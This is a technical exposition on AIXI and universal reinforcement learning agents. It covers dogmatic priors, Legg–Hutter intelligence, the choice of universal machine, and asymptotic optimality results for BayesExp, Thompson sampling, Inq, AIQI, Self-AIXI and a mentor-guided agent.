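| Hell | 0.909 | about 0.4 | 0 |
| ξ | 0.091 | about 0.4 | at most 1 |
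| Average | | about 0.4 | at most 0.091 |

AIXI stays on A forever and earns 0.4 per cycle, while AIμ pulls B and earns 0.9. AIXI's estimate of its own earnings still converges to the true value. A single pull of B would earn 0.9 and show that B doesn't lead to hell. A longer horizon doesn't make AIXI try B, because hell would take away all later reward however far ahead the agent looks.

AIXI would try B if A's reward were low enough. If A gave a reward of only 0.05 and B's expected reward under ξ were 0.9, AIXI would value trying B at 0.9 · 0.091, or about 0.082, and would try it. With a smaller ε, AIXI stays on even worse arms. At ε = 0.01, it would not leave an arm that gave a reward of 0.02.

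If the agent has a finite lifetime, there are only finitely many histories, so one can choose ε below the value of π on all of them. AIXI then follows π for its whole life, so with a finite lifetime every policy is an AIXI for some universal prior.

The problem also affects tasks that Solomonoff's theory handles well. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for π then receives an average reward of 1/3, less than the 1/2 it could expect from guessing at random. It would succeed if it looked only one cycle ahead, because in cycles where it had learned that π was about to be wrong, it would expect almost no reward from following π and would deviate from it.

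In the thesis, Leike reworked the proof by giving each environment its own hell twin, so the class no longer has to contain the mixture and the result applies to many other Bayesian agents. It doesn't apply to a mixture over only ergodic Markov environments when the horizon grows without limit, because the self-optimizing theorem covers that case for any positive weights.

Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference prior" for an agent with two actions and a lifetime of m cycles. The prior's universal machine treats the first m bits of each program as a random key and uses it to scramble the agent's actions before the rest of the program receives them. The percepts are then independent of the agent's actions, so all policies have the same expected reward and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

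### Legg–Hutter intelligence

In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a mathematical measure of intelligence, which they described informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The score of a policy is its average value over all environments in the class, weighted by the universal prior:

Υ(π) = Σ_ν w(ν) · V(π, ν) = V(π, ξ).

The sum in the definition of balanced Pareto optimality is the difference between two Legg–Hutter scores, Υ(AIξ) − Υ(π̃). A policy is therefore balanced Pareto optimal exactly when no other policy has a higher score. AIXI has the highest score because it is defined to maximize the same formula that defines the score.

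This holds only if both also use the same prior. Leike and Hutter derived three consequences from their constructions:

- An AIXI with one universal prior can score as close as one likes to the minimum under another. Some computable policy scores nearly the minimum, because it can store the first k actions of an agent that minimises reward. A dogmatic prior then makes AIXI imitate that policy.
- One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure. Put a weight of 0.99 on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, although the best possible score is at least 0.99.
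- Any computable policy scores nearly the maximum under some universal prior. One example is the policy of doing nothing.

Balanced Pareto optimality does restrict which policies qualify once the prior is fixed, but a different prior can reverse the ranking of policies. Like plain Pareto optimality, it does not measure how close a policy comes to AIμ, because μ is only one of the many environments that contribute to the score.

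### The search for a natural machine

One could object that nobody would choose a universal machine with hell built into it, and Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural without listing the ones people happen to like.

The choice matters less for Kolmogorov complexity. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs once it has read a compiler, so switching machines changes both the complexity of a string and the bound on Solomonoff's prediction errors by at most a constant. The dogmatic prior shows that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

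In his book, Hutter considered requiring a short compiler between the chosen machine and an ordinary reference machine. This would exclude the indifference prior for long lifetimes, since its machine needs m extra bits to run ordinary programs. But the dogmatic prior's machine needs only −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, which is 4 bits for ε = 0.1. The compiler in the other direction describes little more than the reference machine, π and ε, so it is also short when π is a simple policy such as "always pull A". The requirement also does not specify which machine to use as the reference.

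Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* describes a more ambitious attempt, which failed. It begins with a string of a million random bits. On random input, an ordinary machine outputs this string with a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A rigged machine prints the string if its input is 0, and otherwise drops a leading 1 and behaves like the ordinary machine. The rigged machine is also universal, but it outputs the string with a probability of at least one half. It needs one extra bit to imitate the ordinary machine, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it.

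Müller's idea was that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. He let universal machines imitate one another at random and asked how often each would turn up in the long run. If these frequencies settled down, they would give each machine a probability that didn't depend on anyone's choice, but he proved that they don't settle down. One can construct an endless chain of machines, each of which almost always imitates the next, and the process can move down this chain and never return, which he compares to a computer virus.

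Müller also argues that any other approach must fail, because one can always rename the objects that the strings describe, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one naming over another. This argument is less conclusive than his theorem. Even if his approach had worked, it might not have helped much against the dogmatic prior. The rigged machine looks suspicious because imitating it takes a million extra bits, whereas imitating a dogmatic machine for a simple policy takes only a few.

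Averaging over all the universal machines doesn't remove the choice either, because someone still has to choose the weights. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, studies a predictor that mixes the priors of universal machines in this way, and proves that the priors it can produce are exactly those that single universal machines already give.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, abandon the search for absolute simplicity and give the universal machine a store of all the information the observer already has, which they call an "information vantage point". A short program can then look up anything in the store, including a better programming language, so the choice of original machine matters much less. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better only if its code contains information about the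 data that the store lacks.

This is a good answer for prediction, but it doesn't solve AIXI's problem. The theorem of Ebtekar and colleagues concerns the loss on the data the agent receives, and the dogmatic prior predicts those data well. With ε = 0.1, the dogmatic prior gives any history of pulls on A 0.55 times the probability that ξ gives it. The extra prediction loss is less than one bit over the agent's life, while the agent loses 0.5 of reward in every cycle. A well-stocked store might make hell look implausible, but that would have to be shown separately.

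### Optimal by construction

One can also defend AIXI by accepting that its optimality is relative to its prior. If an agent had good reason to believe that trying B leads to hell with probability 0.909, staying on A would be the right decision. AIXI makes the best use of whatever prior it has, so one can blame the prior for a bad result.

I find no error in this defence, but it claims much less than Hutter originally hoped for.

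Hutter wrote in his 2005 book, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal." Leike quotes this sentence in his thesis and replies that AIXI has no remaining optimality result that is both nontrivial and independent of the prior. Hutter had already endorsed much the same conclusion in 2015, when he and Leike called AIXI a "relative theory" that depends on the choice of universal machine.

Recent papers mostly state the weaker claim. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Hutter, Legg and Orseau, write that AIXI "does not achieve the highest reward in every individual environment", but that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior. They describe AIXI as the upper bound of the Legg–Hutter score "by definition", but concede that the choice of universal machine, often treated as irrelevant in the limit, may matter in practice. Kim and Lee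 likewise call Bayes-optimality, or having the highest value in the mixture, "the defining feature of AIXI".

*Quantum AIXI* still describes AIXI as Pareto optimal, which is correct but equally true of an agent that always takes the worst action.

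## Asymptotic optimality: why AIXI stops exploring and which agents reach AIμ's value

Asymptotic optimality compares a learner with AIμ, and its definition contains no prior. After any history h of the learner's interaction with environment μ, AIμ would get value V\*(μ, h) if it took over, while the learner gets V(π, μ, h) by continuing with its policy π. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter call a policy strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if the gap V\*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h) goes to zero with probability one in every environment μ of the class. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average gap over the first n cycles goes to zero as n grows.

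*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of a policy that is weakly but not strongly asymptotically optimal. One arm of a slot machine always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, and the policy pulls the bad arm in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gap is at least 0.01 in each of those cycles, so the policy is not strongly optimal. But it pulls the bad arm in only 20 of the first million cycles, and the average gap goes to zero, so it is weakly optimal.

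### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured in his book that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal for the class of all computable environments. Orseau refuted this in 2010 and returned to the subject in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). His result covers every Bayesian agent that starts with a fixed prior and changes its weights only by conditioning on its history. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key step in the proof is showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They found this somewhat surprising because people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way.

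An environment from Lattimore and Hutter's paper illustrates the mechanism, though this is not Orseau's proof. The action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. The agent suspects that a long run of "down" might unlock a reward of 1 for every later "down". Suppose the run takes up a quarter of the remaining discount weight. If there is no hidden reward, the agent loses 1/4 · 1/2 = 1/8 by trying the run. If there is one, the agent earns 0 during the run and 1 afterwards, for a value of 3/4, which is 1/4 more than "up" gives. The run is worth trying only if the agent gives the hidden reward a probability above 1/3. Since rewards never exceed 1, no hidden reward could add more than 1/2 to the value of "up", and even a gain of 1/2 would justify the run only if its probability exceeded 1/5.

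Each failed run rules out some candidate environments. In the remaining ones, the reward becomes available only later, and their total prior weight shrinks towards zero as the possible starting date gets later. Once the probability is below 1/5, the agent plays "up" forever, for the same reason that AIξ never left button A.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, calculated the values for a simpler case, in which a single "down" is enough. In environment i, which has prior weight 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)), "down" gives reward 0 before cycle i and 1 from then on. In one more environment, which has prior weight 1/2, "down" always gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9. In cycle 0, trying "down" once is worth 0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.45 = 0.5875, more than the 0.5 from "up", so the agent explores.

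Now suppose the agent tries "down" in cycle 100 and gets 0. This rules out environments 0 to 100 and leaves a weight of 102/103 on the environment without a reward. Another test is worth at most 102/103 · 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tests again. The same holds after any failed test from cycle 9 onwards, so the agent makes only finitely many failed tests. If the reward starts after the last of them, the agent earns 0.5 forever while AIμ would earn 1, and the average gap approaches 0.5.

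The dogmatic prior makes AIXI misbehave, but it requires a peculiar choice of universal machine. Orseau's result holds for every prior, so choosing a more natural machine would not avoid it.

### What no deterministic policy can do

Lattimore and Hutter then considered agents other than AIXI. They proved that if the discount weights are computable, no policy that maps each history to a single action is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments.

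The proof uses "up" and "down" again. Suppose a policy is strongly optimal. In the environment where "down" always gives 0, V\* is 1/2. Whenever the policy begins a run of "down" that covers a quarter of the remaining weight, its value is at most 3/8, so the gap is at least 1/8. This can happen only finitely often, so after some cycle T the policy makes no such run. But the class also contains an environment that is identical up to cycle T and in which, from then on, a run of this length unlocks a reward of 1. The policy receives the same percepts in both environments, so it acts the same way and earns at most 1/2. Playing "down" throughout would be worth at least 3/4, so the gap never falls below 1/4, which contradicts strong optimality.

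A computable policy can't even be weakly optimal. An environment can run a copy of the policy's program, as in the proof that AIXI is not computable, and give a reward of 0 for every action the program prescribes and 1 for any other. The average gap between AIμ's value and the policy's value is then 1.

Looking far ahead makes the problem worse. With weights of 1/(k(k+1)), half of the remaining weight at age t lies more than t cycles ahead, so a reward that takes t cycles of "down" to unlock is still worth having. An agent that looks for such rewards must search from cycle t to cycle 2t. By the end of each search, it has spent half its life searching, and its average gap is well above zero. If it makes only finitely many searches, it misses a reward that becomes available later. Lattimore and Hutter concluded that no policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal under this discounting.

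A weakly optimal agent does exist for geometric discounting. It keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and normally follows the optimal policy for the first one consistent with its history. In each cycle t, it also has a probability of 1/t of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log t cycles. With natural logarithms, it explores for only about 100 of the first million cycles on average.

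The effective horizon is constant under geometric discounting, so the bursts eventually become longer than the horizon. If the agent's current model leads it to a policy that is much worse than AIμ's, then following AIμ's policy for one horizon would expose an error in the model. Each random burst has some fixed probability of doing this, and there are infinitely many bursts, so one eventually exposes the error. The agent is not computable because no program can carry out the search for the first consistent environment. Lattimore and Hutter expected that adding a similar exploration component would also make AIXI weakly optimal.

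### BayesExp and Thompson sampling

They later designed BayesExp, which makes this kind of addition to a Bayesian agent and also works in environments that involve chance. It explores by seeking information rather than acting at random. The information gain from a percept measures how far the percept shifts the agent's weights over environments:

Σ_ν w(ν | new history) · log [w(ν | new history) / w(ν | old history)].

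If the weights of two candidates move from 0.8 and 0.2 to about 0.31 and 0.69, the information gain is about 0.82 bits. BayesExp calculates how much information it could expect to gain over the next effective horizon. If this exceeds a threshold, it spends that horizon maximising information gain, and otherwise it acts as AIξ would. The threshold slowly falls to zero. The agent's total expected gain over its life is at most the entropy of the prior, so if that entropy is finite, exploration becomes ever rarer. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

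Thompson sampling dates from 1933 and was originally a method for choosing between uncertain options of the slot-machine kind. Leike and colleagues adapted it to general environments:

1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights w(ν | h).
2. Follow the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon.
3. Update the weights and draw again.

The weight of the true environment stays above some positive number, so the agent keeps drawing it, and each time follows AIμ's policy for a while. If the agent draws an environment that predicts more reward than the true one can give, it acts on that prediction and finds it false. Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap to V\* goes to zero in every environment of any countable class, without BayesExp's condition on the horizon. They call this asymptotic optimality in mean. It allows infinitely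 many bad mistakes, as long as their probability goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues describe the agent as weakly optimal, but Leike and colleagues left that question open, and in general neither weak optimality nor optimality in mean implies the other.

A counterexample shows that Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. The agent can earn 1/2 per cycle by staying where it is, or take a two-step detour that might lead to a reward of 1. The detour never yields that reward, but the agent can't rule out that it will later, so it sets out infinitely often. After the first step it would do best to turn back, but it has committed to the environment it sampled, so it takes the second step. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value after the first step is at least 0.045 below the optimal value, however old the agent is.

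Thompson sampling also has a guarantee for the harder comparison, in which AIμ acts from the first cycle. Regret is the expected total undiscounted reward that an agent loses over m cycles compared with the best policy that knows the environment. HeavenHell shows that an agent can't always avoid large regret, so Leike and colleagues assume that the environment is recoverable. This means that if the optimal policy takes over after t cycles, however badly the agent played them, the difference between the value it can expect and the value it could have expected by acting from the start goes to zero as t grows. Under this assumption, Thompson sampling's regret per cycle goes to zero as m grows.

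The theorem also requires discount weights that are positive and never increase, and a horizon that grows more slowly than age. Geometric weights qualify, but their horizon stays fixed, so the agent has no more time to repair a late mistake than an early one. This makes recoverability very hard to satisfy. Weights of e^(−√t)/√t are more suitable because their horizon grows with age. They put 99% of the remaining weight within the next 940 or so cycles at age 10,000, and within about 9,200 at age one million.

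This exploration can lose a lot of reward. Suppose one known arm gives a reward of 0.999, one of 1,000 other arms gives 1, and the rest give 0. A Bayes-optimal agent pulls the known arm and loses 1 unit of reward over 1,000 cycles. Thompson sampling searches for the arm that gives 1 and loses about 500 units.

### Inq, and two apparent contradictions

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, introduced Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal for all computable environments, including those that involve chance, if its horizon is bounded, as it is under geometric discounting.

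Inq usually acts as AIXI would, but in every cycle it may instead follow an "expedition", a plan for the next m cycles that maximises expected information gain. The probability of following a given expedition is proportional to its expected gain, up to a limit of 1/(m²(m+1)). This limit is 1/2 for an expedition of one cycle, 1/12 for two and 1/1,100 for ten. Inq decides in every cycle whether to continue, so it completes a ten-cycle expedition only if it chooses that expedition ten times in a row.

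That is rare, but if the expected gain kept returning to some fixed level, Inq would complete infinitely many such expeditions and gain unlimited information. This is impossible because its prior has finite entropy, so the expected gains and the probability of exploring go to zero. As they do, Inq comes to predict accurately what would follow from any plan of a given length, including the plan AIμ would choose, so acting on its predictions becomes nearly optimal.

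Lattimore and Hutter's proof that strong optimality is impossible covers only policies without randomness, so Inq doesn't contradict it. A deterministic policy either makes the run of "down" that loses reward or doesn't. Inq makes it with a small probability, and even in the middle of a run it will probably go back to "up" in the next cycle, so its expected loss remains small. Exploration can continue forever even as its probability falls. An agent that tests something with probability 1/t in cycle t makes about 14 tests on average in the first million cycles, and the expected number grows without limit.

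Inq cannot serve as the rival in Hutter's 2002 theorem, so it cannot be used to show that AIXI is self-optimizing. The theorem requires a rival that approaches V\* on AIXI's histories, and Inq does so only on its own. If AIXI had played "up" for a million cycles, Inq would still have to find out what "down" does. Lattimore and Hutter made the same point about their weakly optimal agent, which "must be allowed to choose its actions itself."

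Inq is not computable, and Cohen and colleagues note that no computable policy, random or not, can be strongly optimal for this class. They also suspect, but have not proved, that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal for it.

One can approximate Inq for small classes of environments. Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation in mazes with a single reward dispenser, averaging over 50 runs. In a ten-by-ten maze, it did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. In a twenty-by-twenty maze, it matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling, probably because the Thompson sampler often drew a maze whose dispenser lay beyond its six-step planning horizon and then wandered at random instead of looking at new tiles.

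### AIQI and the repair of Self-AIXI

BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all learn which environment they are in. Kim and Lee proved a similar result for AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), which has no model of the environment. AIQI uses a Bayesian mixture to predict its future discounted reward after each possible action. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but with a small fixed probability τ it acts at random instead.

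For any ε above zero, one can choose AIQI's settings so that, with probability one, its gap to V\* eventually stays at or below ε, up to fluctuations that vanish. The random actions never become rarer, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a gap of zero. A small ε requires rare exploration and fine-grained prediction. For ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the proof requires at least 10,000 levels of predicted reward and a τ of at most 0.0001, which is one random action in 10,000 cycles.

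The theorem also requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the mixture must give positive weight to the correct predictor of AIQI's rewards. This requirement is circular because those rewards depend on AIQI's actions, which depend on the mixture. Kim and Lee point to a known solution that uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that consult the same device.

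Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in 2023. It learns a model of its environment and a model of its own behaviour, and picks the action that looks best if it behaves as usual afterwards. In 2025 Cole Wyeth pointed out that the original proof of its asymptotic optimality relied on unjustified assumptions. Kim and Lee removed those assumptions by making the agent take random actions with a fixed probability, as AIQI does. They proved that this modified Self-AIXI is asymptotically optimal to within ε, though the proof still assumes that the agent's models include its true environment and its own true policy.

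### Optimal in a trap

Under all these guarantees, an agent in a trap counts as optimal, as in HeavenHell, because AIμ could do no better from there. Lattimore and Hutter noticed this in 2011 and thought it unavoidable for learning in environments where some mistakes are permanent. Leike and colleagues added that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore the traps, since any of them might hide a large reward.

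Cohen and colleagues turned this remark into a theorem in 2020. They call an event, such as the destruction of the agent, accessible infinitely often if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed computable plan lasting k cycles would cause the event with probability above a fixed ε. They also assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value does not approach the maximum of 1. Then, with probability one, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent either causes any given event or loses access to it.

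The proof shows that such an agent must try everything. Suppose it carried out the plan only five times in its life. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the sixth attempt and then gives a reward of 1 forever. The agent's history would be the same in both environments, and its value would stay below 1, while a sixth attempt would be worth 1 in the second environment. Its value there would never converge to the optimal value, which contradicts strong optimality. So the agent must keep carrying out the plan. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 459 separate attempts is below 1%.

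For weakly optimal agents, the theorem covers only events for which opportunities arise in a positive fraction of all cycles. Cohen and colleagues add that BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq try everything even if there is a heaven.

They call an agent "incapacitated" if it has lost the ability to destroy itself. This definition is more debatable than the theorem, because an agent could also lose that ability by reaching a safe place. They concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself, but argue that an advanced agent in the real world could lose this ability only along with many others. The theorem also doesn't show how soon the agent would be destroyed or incapacitated.

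This makes it look less like a defect that AIXI stops exploring, and Cohen and colleagues call this behavior reasonable. In an online discussion of their paper, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader asked why they had not recommended Bayes-optimality instead. The reply was that one can say little about how much a Bayes-optimal agent will explore or learn, because that depends entirely on its prior.

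Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a human. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor's actions, the more likely it is to hand over control. If its horizon is bounded and its priors include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. This guarantee compares Mentee with the mentor rather than with AIμ, so Mentee may remain far below V\* if the mentor is poor.
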